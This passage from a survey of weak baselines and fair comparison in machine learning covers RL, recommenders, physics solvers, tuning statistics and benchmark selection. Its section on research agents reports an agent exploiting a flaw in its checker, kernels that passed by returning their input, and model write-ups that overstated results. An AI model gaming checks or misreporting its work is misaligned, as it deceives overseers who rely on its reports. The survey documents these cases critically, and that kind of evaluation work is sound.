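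They conclude that this rules out Qwen's general mathematical ability as the explanation. The experiment can't quite do that, because the new problems differ from MATH-500 in more than their novelty. They involve chains of 5 or 10 calculations with long decimal answers, which Qwen got exactly right so rarely that the experiment needed a graded reward. Random rewards should also fail here if they only help with tasks that a model can already do fairly well.

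Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed that alternative, which they call model-task alignment, in *Mirage or Method?*, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. They measure it by how often a model solves a problem within k attempts. Their tests included Operation, a set of reasoning problems that showed no sign of contamination but that both of their models could often solve, and SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles that neither could often solve.

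| Model and test | Start | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Format rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 55.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 68.8 |

Random rewards helped both models on Operation, which suggests that they can work without contamination. Training on one problem and training only with penalties for wrong answers followed a similar pattern. These two methods brought Qwen close to full RL on MATH-500, with scores of 65.2 and 68.7 respectively, but left it at 0.8 and 1.5 on SynLogic. Correct rewards improved both models on all three tests.

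However, the study's own baseline is weak. It puts untrained Qwen2.5-7B at 40.8 on MATH-500, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6. The model trained with random rewards scored 57.5, which is below that, so its whole gain might have come from adapting to the test. The same could be true of Llama on Operation, where rewarding the format alone gave almost as large a gain as random rewards. This explanation fits Qwen on Operation less well, because format rewards added 10 points there and random rewards added 26.

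Later work has not settled the matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training data were uncontaminated because none of the data sets are among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources, though such a list may omit parts of a large collection of web text. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and this happened in OLMo, Qwen and Llama models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models.

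Tests that can't separate memory from skill also make RL methods hard to compare. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained models with RL on the test problems themselves, and these models scored almost the same as models trained on the ordinary training problems. When training on the test problems adds almost nothing, a better method has little room to score higher.

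## How often baselines are too weak across machine learning

The disputes over language models, GANs, optimizers and reinforcement learning became well known because a better baseline changed the conclusion, so they can't show how common weak baselines are. Several studies have tried to estimate the rate by checking many papers. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, judged that 60 of 76 papers (79 percent) on solving the equations of fluid flow used a weak baseline. A similar audit of methods for designing structures found unequal comparisons in 29 to 39 percent of the papers that claimed a speedup.

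### Early warnings

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2017), Henderson and colleagues warned that chance and small details of the code could decide which method looked best. They ran one algorithm ten times with the same settings and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed so much that they could have come from different algorithms. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), many apparent improvements in the field still shrink or disappear when researchers tune the baseline properly.

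Lin (2019) raised the problem of weak baselines in text retrieval, the task of finding documents that match a query. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) report in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* that Lin examined two neural methods from leading conferences and found that they did not significantly outperform carefully tuned older ones. They also cite a 2009 study by Armstrong and colleagues, which concluded that the reported gains in retrieval "don't add up". Gains can't accumulate if each new paper measures its improvement against the same weak baseline.

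Musgrave and colleagues (2020) compared older and newer loss functions under one corrected protocol in metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together and different ones far apart. According to Yang and Wang's summary in *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization* (2026), the improvements over time were marginal at best. This finding concerns the field's overall progress and doesn't show what share of papers had a weak baseline.

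### Recommender systems

Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues searched the 2015 to 2018 proceedings of four conference series and found 18 papers that proposed a deep learning method for suggesting a ranked list of items to a user. They could reproduce only seven, because the others lacked working code or usable data. They then added simple methods to the experiments in those seven papers, such as recommending the most popular items to everyone or recommending what people with similar histories liked. They tried 35 settings for each simple method that needed tuning, and ran the neural methods with their published settings.

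Simple methods often beat six of the seven neural recommendation methods. On the Epinions data set, for example, one neural method put the right item among its top five suggestions in 42 percent of tests, while recommending the five most popular items did so in 54 percent. The seventh neural method clearly beat the simple methods, but didn't consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

Simple methods beat the neural ones in six of the seven papers tested, or 86 percent, but the other 11 of the 18 papers remained untested. Depending on those results, simple methods could have beaten anywhere from 6 to 17 of the 18. The comparison also included several simple methods, any of which could win, and some of their leads were small. On another data set, the best simple method found the right item in 82.3 percent of tests and the neural method in 80.7 percent. A lead that small undermines the claim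 that the neural method is better, without showing that the simple one is.

*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), an extended version of an earlier paper, reported that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural methods.

### Speed claims in physics and engineering

McGreivy and Hakim studied partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as the speed of a fluid change in space and time. Engineers have long solved them with numerical methods that divide space into a grid. A coarser grid gives a faster but less accurate answer. Comparing a less accurate neural network with a very accurate solver therefore exaggerates the network's speedup, because the solver could also run much faster at the network's level of accuracy.

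They checked whether each paper compared the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, and whether its baseline was an efficient method for that equation. According to their list of reasons, 25 of the 60 papers with weak baselines had used an inefficient method or program as a baseline. The other 35 failed only the first check. Fourteen papers passed both checks, and two were doubtful.

They were fairly lenient, passing a paper on a test when they were unsure. But the two of them made all the judgements, and their search started from researchers they already knew. Their reruns are stronger evidence. When they repeated ten papers' comparisons with a better baseline, the baseline beat the machine learning method in seven. The ten were mostly highly cited papers on simple one- and two-dimensional problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field.

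Yang and Wang adapted these tests to topology optimisation, which decides where to put material so that a structure is as stiff as possible or conducts heat well. In a random sample of papers, they found 28 whose main claim concerned speed or cost. Language models judged that 8 of the 28 lacked evidence of equal design quality. After seeing those verdicts, Yang and Wang reviewed the papers themselves and counted 11.

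These figures differ from the 79 percent for fluid equations partly because the definitions differ. McGreivy and Hakim counted a paper if it failed either test, and only a little over half of their papers failed the test of equal accuracy. With just 28 papers, the 95 percent confidence interval around the language models' figure is also wide, running from 13 to 49 percent.

Yang and Wang also ran the published code for eight methods on one computer. For Optimize Any Topology, a diffusion model that generates designs, they corrected the comparison in steps.

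| Comparison on a 256 × 256 grid | Speedup of the diffusion model |
|---|---|
| Implied by the published times | 134 |
| Both published programs on one computer | 78.6 |
| Classical method with an efficient equation solver | 18.6 |
| The same, stopped once its design was as good | 3.5 |

The efficient solver used only techniques that predate the diffusion model. The last figure favours the classical method, because Yang and Wang found the right stopping point after the runs, and a user wouldn't know it in advance. It is also the median for five test problems, and on two of them the classical method did not match the diffusion model within 150 steps.

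### Baseline scores that were already out of date

A paper can also have a weak baseline because its authors missed a better published score. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used language models to collect 27,723 results from 885 papers on graph learning. Graph learning makes predictions about networks, such as linked web pages or the atoms in a molecule. In 67.1 percent of the papers analysed, at least one method scored significantly lower than another paper had already reported for the same method.

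Two thirds of papers can contain a baseline score that is too low even if only a small share of all scores are too low. The collection has about 31 results per paper, so if each had an independent 3.5 percent chance of being out of date, 67 percent of papers would contain at least one outdated result. The share of individual results that are out of date is much higher on some data sets, reaching 29.6 percent on one called Actor. Some of the better scores may come from different test procedures, and the best of many published scores is likely to include some luck.

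Ritzert also measured how much the low baseline scores mattered. In 38.5 percent of the cases where another paper had reached a better score with the same method, that score closed at least half the gap between the reported baseline and the record. For example, if a paper reports 70 points for a baseline and the record is 80, a score of 75 closes half the gap.

Later papers can also treat a baseline as stronger than its creators claimed. The Well, a 2024 collection of physics simulations, came with scores for four neural networks. Its creators presented the scores as examples, from networks given little or no tuning and at most 12 hours per training run. According to *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset* (Pincha, Dimnaku and colleagues, 2026), other researchers then used the scores as if the networks had been fully tuned.

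Two of the four networks are neural operators, which learn to turn one state of a physical system into the next. The Fourier neural operator (FNO) does this by adjusting waves of different lengths, and the TFNO is a version with compressed parameters. Pincha and colleagues tuned only the TFNO, trying some tens of configurations per data set within the same 12-hour limit. Their models also saw only one earlier state of the system, whereas the published ones could use up to four. The error measure is

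$$\text{VRMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}[(y-\hat{y})^2]}{\text{Var}(y)}}$$

where y is the true value and ŷ the prediction. A model that always predicts the average scores 1, and lower is better.

The tuned TFNO had a lower error than both published operators on 15 of 17 tasks. On a simulation of two mixing fluids, the tuned TFNO had an error of 0.13, while all four published networks had errors above 10, more than ten times the error of predicting the average.

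These results don't show that the TFNO is the best of the four designs, because nobody tuned the other three in the same way. The two convolutional networks might improve just as much with tuning, and on six tasks at least one published network had a lower error than the tuned TFNO even without it. The time limit also affects the ranking. On a task with sound waves in a maze, the tuned TFNO had about 1.4 times the error of the best published convolutional network after 12 hours of training. With 36 hours and new settings, the TFNO had roughly a third of the error of that convolutional network, which had trained for only 12 hours. Pincha and colleagues used just one random seed, and seven of their runs were still improving when time ran out. They advise against using even their own scores as a benchmark.

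### Simple baselines built by a language model

Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, automated the search for missing baselines. They took 36 prediction tasks from deep learning papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals, and had Claude Opus 5 write a baseline program for each. They measured its strength as

$$\frac{M_{\text{baseline}} - M_{\text{trivial}}}{M_{\text{published}} - M_{\text{trivial}}}$$

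M is the score on the task, and the trivial method makes a fixed guess, such as the most common answer. If the trivial method scores 50, the published method 90, and the new baseline 88, the strength is 0.95.

The typical strength was 0.955, and on 12 of the 36 tasks the baseline matched or beat the published method. Some of the programs were not very simple, though. The main restrictions were a 30-minute time limit, no graphics card and no pretrained networks. The programs could still train neural networks, and 47 of the 157 that produced a score used PyTorch. The language model also had access to the published score for most tasks, but not to the test answers. The sample covers only papers with public data. The results show that many published methods have little or no lead over a program that a language model can write in one attempt, but accuracy may not have been the papers' only aim.

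### Research by AI agents

AI agents that do research can choose poor baselines too. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that many agent-written papers compare mainly against older or easier methods. One paper, on data cleaning, closely resembled an existing method, ShapleyPipe, but did not cite it or compare against it.

In *AutoTuneBench* (Chen, 2026), an agent rewrote a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. The result was 10.6 times as fast as a naive first draft, but only 2.03 times as fast as the version the search started from. That version was already about 5.2 times as fast as the draft, so most of the 10.6-fold speedup did not come from the agent's search.

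Chen compares this with the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent from Sakana AI whose reported speedup fell from 3.13 to 1.49. The cause there was different. The agent had exploited a flaw in the program that checked its work, and a fair baseline wouldn't have caught that. Chen's own agent produced two kernels that seemed 61,000 times as fast because they returned their input unchanged, which happened to be the right answer for the test data.

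Chen also compared the agent with a baseline program that made random changes. On one task where little improvement was possible, random changes produced a kernel that ran in 2.47 milliseconds, about as fast as the agent's best. The agent was more reliable, with 11 to 14 usable attempts out of 20, compared with 3 for random changes. On a wider set of standard kernel tasks, the agent produced a correct program for 51 percent, and the median speedup over ordinary PyTorch was 1.0001 times.

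Tuning explains much less of the gains in *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026). Four agents tried to improve the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks, and at least one agent succeeded on each. To measure the effect of tuning, Zhong and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 change only the hyperparameters on six of the benchmarks, with the same time and hardware. The table shows the percentage improvement over the published model.

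| Benchmark | Any change allowed (average of four runs) | Tuning only |
|---|---|---|
| ATAT (astronomy) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| DART-Eval (genomics) | 6.1 | 2.7 |
| TIDMAD (dark matter) | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| CheMixHub (chemistry) | 11.6 | 1.4 |
| Mars-Bench (images of Mars) | 45.9 | 4.3 |
| PFDelta (power grids) | 47.9 | 4.6 |

Tuning recovered almost half the gain on DART-Eval and TIDMAD, but only about a tenth on the last three benchmarks. One reason is that the starting models were fairly strong. Researchers had already tuned 10 of the 20, and Zhong and colleagues checked that each one reproduced properly.

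However, a well-tuned baseline can still be weak because of its design. Much of the gain on Mars-Bench came from replacing one object detector with another that the benchmark's creators could have used. Zhong and colleagues attribute almost all the agents' gains to such familiar engineering. PFDelta is a partial exception, because in two of four runs the agent changed what the network was trained to minimise. The gain was about 65 percent in those runs and about 31 percent in the other two.

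In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested invention more directly. It asked models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and measured their improvement as a share of the human method's. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15 percent and Claude Fable 5 reached 2 percent, though their write-ups made the results sound better. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew the human method. This measure is harder to inflate than a speedup over a weak baseline because it shows how much improvement was possible. The AI company Prime Intellect also found no fundamentally new method when it tested research agents without internet access, and the best ideas resembled existing ones.

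### Which re-evaluations get published

A study that overturns a well-known result is easier to publish and more likely to attract attention than one that confirms it. Suppose researchers re-evaluate 100 papers and find a misleading baseline in 30. If they publish 80 percent of those findings but only 20 percent of the confirmations, readers will see 24 failures and 14 confirmations, which is an apparent failure rate of 63 percent instead of the true 30 percent.

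McGreivy and Hakim found strong signs of this kind of selection in papers on new methods. Of the 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard solver, 61 mentioned speed or the amount of computation in the abstract. Of 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, which researchers know to be slower than standard solvers on such problems, only five mentioned either in the abstract and only seven mentioned either anywhere. Nobody has measured the effect as directly for re-evaluations, but the researchers who publish them face similar incentives.

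Studies that define their sample before testing anything are less vulnerable to selection bias, because they have to count the papers that pass. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues searched whole conference proceedings, and Yang and Wang sampled at random. But researchers still choose which field to examine, and are more likely to pick one where they already suspect a problem. For example, McGreivy and Hakim wrote their two tests after noticing the same mistakes in several papers. The published rates are therefore better evidence about the fields studied than about machine learning as a whole.

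### New methods that held up

Three of the ten methods that McGreivy and Hakim retested kept an advantage over the stronger baseline. One was the Fourier neural operator, whose speedup fell from as much as 1,000 times to 7 times. The original comparison had used a solver on a grid of 64 by 64 points, but a different solver matched the network's accuracy on a grid of 7 by 7 cells. A second neural operator was also still 7 times as fast as the stronger baseline. The third method learns how to approximate an equation on a coarse grid. Bar-Sinai and colleagues, who developed it, reported that it needed 4 to 8 times fewer numbers to describe the solution. Against the stronger baseline, it needed 2 to 4 times fewer.

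Papers with strong baselines also tended to report smaller gains. In topology optimisation, one neural network reduced the number of steps in a simulation whose classical part was already efficient. Its inventors reported a speedup of 1.16, and Yang and Wang measured 1.145. A generator that produces a finished design in one step kept a speedup of more than 10,000, but only against its inventors' own classical program, which needed over 4,600 simulations per design. A better classical algorithm might remove much of that advantage.

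Deep learning also kept its lead on 24 of the 36 tasks from scientific journals. On six of them, the automatic baseline improved on a trivial guess by less than half as much as the published method did. All six used raw data, such as genetic sequences or the positions of atoms, where a simple method has to identify which features matter. But the automatic baselines did about as well as deep learning on several other tasks with the same kinds of data.

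## How to compare methods fairly and report the result

In 2018, two position papers blamed weak comparisons on incentives in machine learning research. Sculley and others warned that experimental rigour had not kept pace with new results. They argued that reviewers often expect a paper to beat the best existing score, so researchers gain more from a win than from finding out what caused it. Lipton and Steinhardt added that reviewers favour technical novelty, which gives authors a reason to credit a new architecture with a gain that came from tuning. Reviewers may accept a strong result with a weak explanation because they doubt that rejecting the paper would lead to a better one.

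Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that reviewers ask whether they would have accepted the paper if its authors had done a worse job. Suppose one paper reports a simple idea that improves a score and two others that failed, while a second paper combines all three and reports the same improvement without an ablation. Reviewers should prefer the first paper because readers learn more from it, even though the second looks like more work.

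This advice helps readers learn where a gain came from, but not how much tuning each method received. Later researchers proposed ways to report the amount of tuning.

### The expected best score after n trials

In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed reporting the best score a researcher could expect after any given number of tuning trials. They calculated this score exactly, whereas Lucic and colleagues had estimated it for GANs by resampling.

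Suppose that higher scores are better and that each trial uses random settings. The best of n trials is at most v only if all n scores are at most v, which has probability P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. Subtracting the probability that the best score is below v leaves the probability that it is exactly v. The expected best score is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } n] = \sum_v v\,\left[P(V \le v)^n - P(V < v)^n\right]$$

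The sum covers every score v observed in the search, and each probability is the share of trials with such a score.

For example, method A's five trials score 70, 72, 74, 76 and 80, and method B's score 73, 74, 75, 76 and 77.

| Trials | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| 2 | 76.3 | 75.8 |
| 3 | 77.4 | 76.2 |
| 5 | 78.5 | 76.6 |

B is the better choice for someone who can run only one trial, and A is better for everyone else. Readers couldn't see this from a paper that reported only the best scores, 80 and 77. The formula gives A 78.5 after five trials instead of 80 because five new random trials might not find a setting that scores 80. If a fifth of all settings score 80, the probability that five trials miss them all is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent.

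Dodge and colleagues found such reversals in real comparisons. They ran 50 trials each of logistic regression (a simple linear method) and a convolutional network on classifying the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than ten trials, and the network was better with more. They also compared keeping ELMo, a set of pretrained word representations, fixed with adjusting it during training. With less than two hours of computation, simpler word vectors did better than either. Keeping ELMo fixed, as an earlier paper had recommended, was best with between about 6 hours and a day, but adjusting it was better with ten days.

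The calculation can also estimate the budget needed to reach a published score. In one published comparison, Dodge and colleagues concluded that the baselines' budget had been too small. In another, they estimated that the result took about 18 days on a graphics card, which the paper had not mentioned. These estimates are rough because Dodge and colleagues assumed random search but suspect that the original researchers tuned by hand.

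The method needs no extra training, since it uses trials that researchers already ran and usually discard. But the trials must be independent. Melis and colleagues' automatic tuner chose each new setting using earlier results, so the method wouldn't apply to its 1,500 runs.

### Bias, short searches and the choice of range

In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved that the formula gives values that are too low on average. It treats the n results as if each were put back in the list before the next was drawn, so the same trial can be drawn more than once. They proposed averaging the best score over every set of n different trials instead. The example has only one set of five different trials, so this version gives 80 and 77, and A's lead grows from 1.9 points to 3.0.

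The bias can reverse a ranking. Tang and colleagues simulated searches based on real tuning results for an LSTM and a simpler network, both text classifiers. With 25 trials of each, the original formula on average put the simpler network ahead at budgets of 20 to 25 trials, although the LSTM's true expected best score was higher.

The original team replied in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021). At the full budget, the unbiased version depends entirely on the single best trial, so it varies more from one search to the next. In their experiments, it picked the wrong model more often than the original formula, which they still recommend. This is a good argument for using the original formula to choose between two methods, because an estimate that is slightly too low for both can still rank them correctly.

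Neither version is reliable after a short search, however. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, drew two samples of 25 trials from the same tuning results for the LSTM and the simpler network. The LSTM took the lead after 13 or 20 trials in one sample, depending on the formula, but never in the other. The bootstrap reveals little of this uncertainty, because resampling can't produce a score better than the best one already seen. Tang and colleagues found that, at a budget of 20, intervals meant to contain the true value 95 percent of the time did so only about 70 percent of the time. They note that the intervals Lucic and colleagues calculated for GANs have the same problem.

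Lourie and colleagues therefore developed reliable confidence bands for the whole curve. They start with upper and lower limits for F(y), the probability that one trial scores at most y. The probability that the best of k trials scores at most y is F(y)ᵏ, so raising both limits to the power k gives limits for that probability. Their bands use the median instead of the mean, because a mean can depend heavily on very rare scores.

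Useful bands take many trials. At 80 percent confidence, Lourie and colleagues needed about 6.25 trials for each step of the curve, so supporting a claim about budgets of up to 20 trials would take about 125 trials. Fewer can be enough when two methods differ greatly. With 48 trials each, the bands for DeBERTaV3, a BERT-type language model, and its predecessor DeBERTa did not overlap for a substantial part of the curve, which Lourie and colleagues consider strong evidence that the newer model is better.

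None of these calculations can correct a badly chosen search range. Lourie and colleagues point out that a method with a small enough range will always seem easy to tune. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, show how much the range can matter. They repeated a well-known experiment on CIFAR-10 that had tuned the learning rate for several optimizers and left Adam's other settings at their defaults. Plain SGD gave higher accuracy than Adam, but the difference disappeared when they also tuned Adam's ε, the small constant in the denominator of its update.

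There is a simple reason why ε matters. If ε is much larger than √v, Adam's step becomes

$$\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon} \approx \frac{\eta}{\epsilon}\,m$$

When ε is large, Adam takes nearly the same step as SGD with momentum, which follows a running average of past gradients, at a learning rate of η/ε. Adam should therefore not end up far behind SGD with momentum if the search includes large values of ε. Cooper and colleagues stress that significance tests don't prevent mistakes caused by the choice of search range. They measure chance within the chosen range and can't show that a different range would have changed the result.

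*Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) also reports that the choice between SGD with momentum and Adam depended on the learning rate. It acknowledges that researchers still have to choose a search range, but argues that this is more principled than choosing single values. If a paper states its ranges, readers can at least see which settings it left out and test them.

### How many runs a claim needs

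A paper that compares two methods often tunes each once, retrains the best settings with a few random seeds and reports the averages. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) found that this practice leaves out most of the uncertainty. They studied two image tasks, two BERT tasks and one biology task. For each task, they varied one source of randomness at a time, with 200 runs per source.

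The largest source was the choice of examples for training and testing. The initial parameter values usually caused less than half as much variance, and repeating the hyperparameter search caused about as much as the initial values. The size of the test set explains much of the effect of the data. If a classifier is right with probability p on each of n independent examples, its measured accuracy has a standard deviation of

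$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a classifier that is right 90 percent of the time, this is 0.95 points with 1,000 test examples and 0.3 points with 10,000.

Runs that share a test set or a hyperparameter search tend to be too high or too low together. If σ is the standard deviation of one run and ρ is the correlation between runs, the average of k runs has a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

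As the number of runs grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second approaches ρσ². With a correlation of 0.2, no number of runs is more informative than five independent ones. Lucic and colleagues retrained each GAN 50 times with its best setting, but that setting came from a single search.

The ideal remedy is to repeat the whole search for every run, but this takes a lot of compute. Repeating a search of 100 trials 100 times takes 10,000 training runs, while one search followed by 100 reruns takes 200. Bouthillier and colleagues measured 1,070 hours for the ideal method and 21 hours for the single search with reruns. They recommend the single search, but with new data splits, initial values and data order in every rerun, which takes no more compute than changing only the initial values. On the task where changing only the initial values worked best, 100 reruns were as informative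 as two ideal repeats. When everything except the search changed, 100 reruns were as informative as 2 to 100 ideal repeats, depending on the task.

Bouthillier and colleagues also propose judging a lead by P(A > B), the probability that method A beats method B in a single pair of runs, instead of by the difference in averages. They consider A meaningfully better if this probability could plausibly be 75 percent or more and chance alone can't explain the lead. If the two methods' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, 75 percent corresponds to a lead of about one standard deviation. The researchers simulated several ways of deciding whether one method is better.

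| Method of comparison | False improvements accepted | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|
| One run of each method | About 10% | About 75% |
| Averages of 50 runs, with a fixed minimum lead | Under 5% | About 90% |
| Probability of outperforming, 50 runs | About 5% | About 30% |

The comparison of averages did badly because it required a minimum lead of about two standard deviations, which Bouthillier and colleagues had chosen to match the typical size of published improvements. A method with that lead would win about 92 percent of single comparisons, so the rule misses many smaller improvements. The result shows a problem with fixed thresholds, not with averaging.

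A standard formula by the statistician Noether shows how many pairs of runs such a test needs. To keep the risks of a false alarm and of a missed improvement at 5 percent each, the number is

$$N \ge \left(\frac{1.645 + 1.645}{\sqrt{6}\,(P - 0.5)}\right)^2$$

where P is the true probability that A beats B. This gives 29 pairs if P is 75 percent, 12 if it is 90 percent and 181 if it is 60 percent. Small improvements therefore need far more runs than most papers report. For large language models, even 12 runs are usually out of the question. Their training loss varies little between seeds, though, which makes single runs more informative than they are on a small test of mathematics problems.

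### Tuning on the test set

Textbooks forbid tuning on the test set because it makes the winner's score too high, an effect called the winner's curse. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction for this effect when people use a language model benchmark repeatedly and adapt to the results.

Choosing settings and reporting scores on the same data is nevertheless common. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) lists BERT and RoBERTa among the models whose developers did this. The answers for GLUE's test sets are secret, so researchers often use the development set for both purposes.

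Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models to measure the effect of choosing a model by its test score. They used eight network designs on each of five benchmarks: CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D (handwritten digits turned into one-dimensional signals) and three language tasks from GLUE. Each design had 30 runs per benchmark. In each run, they drew a new split of the data and trained the design with 30 random settings. They then picked one model by validation score and another by test score, and compared the two on the test set. The table shows the range of differences across the eight designs, in percentage points of accuracy.

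| Benchmark | Average inflation | Standard deviation between runs | Change in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08–0.18 | 0.21–0.29 | None |
| MNIST-1D | 0.72–1.56 | 1.76–2.54 | None |
| RTE | 1.26–2.81 | 1.75–2.73 | None |
| MRPC | 0.99–1.58 | 1.21–1.41 | One neighbouring pair |
| CoLA | 0.20–0.85 | 0.76–0.97 | One neighbouring pair |

Tuning every design on the test set raised all the scores by similar amounts, so the rankings hardly changed. The two pairs that swapped places were only 0.30 and 0.14 points apart before, much less than the variation between runs. But when only one design was tuned on the test set and its rivals were tuned on validation data, 18 of the 40 designs moved up. On RTE, for example, BERT rose from fifth place to third.

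Fregonara and colleagues call the inflation small because it is usually below the standard deviation between runs. This is reassuring only for single runs, because averaging 30 runs reduces the random error on RTE to about 0.4 points but leaves the inflation at 1.3 points or more.

The stable rankings also depend on how the experiment was set up. Every design had the same 30 trials, each independent of the others. If a researcher spends months adjusting a new method after looking at its test scores, but only an afternoon tuning the baseline, this could inflate the new method's scores much more than the baseline's. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that guided or manual searches might have larger effects. On CIFAR-10, the designs' scores were so far apart that tuning on the test set could hardly have changed their order.

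Other evidence suggests that repeated use of a test set harms rankings less than it could in theory. When researchers tested models on newly collected images, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points for ImageNet, but the models stayed in much the same order. Fregonara and colleagues attribute most of the drop to differences between the old and new images.

### When the choice of benchmark decides the winner

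In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) warn that even a sound ranking on one set of tasks can change on another. They compared the scores of about 55 models from Narang and colleagues' study of Transformer variants on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. Across the 70 ways to choose four of the eight tasks, six different models came first, and there were almost 60 different lists of the top three.

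On Long Range Arena, a benchmark for Transformers that handle long inputs, the model with the best overall score did not come first on any of the five tasks analysed. Leaving out one task sometimes changed the overall winner. In a collection of Atari games, the ranking on a typical single game correlated at only about 0.49 with the ranking by median score over all the games.

These results overstate the effect of the tasks themselves, at least on SuperGLUE. Most of the models tested there were small variations on one Transformer, and their scores after fine-tuning were noisy. If two models are equally good, chance will put one ahead on some tasks and the other ahead on the rest. Dehghani and colleagues don't separate this noise from real differences in what the models do well.

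This may partly explain the contrast with the stable rankings of image classifiers in the essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Rankings can be stable for clearly different models but not for close competitors, and most papers that claim a new record compare close competitors.

The choice of tasks can also consistently favour one kind of design, and more runs won't fix that. Seven of the eight tasks in the original GLUE involve the relationship between two or more pieces of text. Dehghani and colleagues argue that this suits Transformers, which can compare every word of one text with every word of the other. Once a benchmark is established, reviewers ask for results on it whether or not it suits the method, so designs with other strengths get less attention.

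Recommender systems have no standard benchmark, so researchers can pick data sets on which their method happens to do well. Reporting the score on every task, and not only the average, helps readers whether or not a standard benchmark exists. It also shows whether a new method leads on most tasks or gets its high average from one or two.

### Checklists and reproducibility programmes

Dodge and colleagues ended their paper with a list of details to report, including the search method, the range of each hyperparameter, the number of trials and the validation scores. They checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a leading 2018 conference on language processing, and none reported everything on the list.

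Conferences soon began to ask for such details. In 2019, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, introduced a checklist for authors, a policy encouraging them to submit code, and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers. The organisers reported that the share of accepted papers with code rose from under half in 2018 to about three quarters in 2019. Dehghani and colleagues proposed a checklist for reviewers on the choice and use of benchmarks.

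Language processing conferences adopted a checklist based partly on Dodge and colleagues' list. In 2023, Magnusson, Smith and Dodge analysed more than 10,000 responses to it. They found that papers reported hyperparameters and validation scores more often after the checklist was introduced, and that submissions with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted. Smith and Dodge had helped write the original list, so they were partly evaluating their own work. The link with acceptance may also arise because papers with better experiments have more to report.

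Both findings concern disclosure, and neither shows that baselines became stronger. An author can truthfully report the search range and number of trials for a new method and still copy the baseline's score from an older paper. The weak AdamW baselines and low starting scores of recent years appeared long after such checklists had become routine, although many of those papers first circulated as preprints, before any conference had checked them. A more useful question would be how many trials each method in the results table received.

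Checklists can also have drawbacks. Lipton and Steinhardt warned in 2018 that overworked reviewers may fall back on a "check-list" mentality and reward formulaic papers over more ambitious ones.

### The cost of full tuning

One objection to this advice is that only rich laboratories can afford to follow it. Fregonara and colleagues used about 8,000 hours (11 months) of graphics card time to study fairly small models. Bouthillier and colleagues used 6.4 years of graphics card time to compare ideal methods with ones that need less computation. If reviewers demanded a full search for every baseline, a small university group could hardly publish on large models.

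Lipton and Steinhardt take a version of this objection seriously. They cite the 2012 paper whose neural network won the ImageNet competition and made deep learning popular. The paper combined several techniques without ablations, and researchers later found some of them unnecessary. But the experiments took a lot of computation for their time, and waiting for the ablations might have held the field back more than it helped. In many other cases, they say, better experiments would take only a few extra days. That estimate is reasonable for a small classifier but not for pretraining a language model.

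A fair comparison requires equal tuning, but this doesn't have to take many trials. A group that can run only 20 trials can give 10 to its new method and 10 to the baseline. If the new method performs better, the group should claim only that it is better after 10 trials. This is narrower than claiming a new record, but the experiment can support it. When one method takes longer to train, equal computation is a fairer standard than an equal number of trials. Lourie and colleagues calculate the total by multiplying the number of trials by the average computation per trial.

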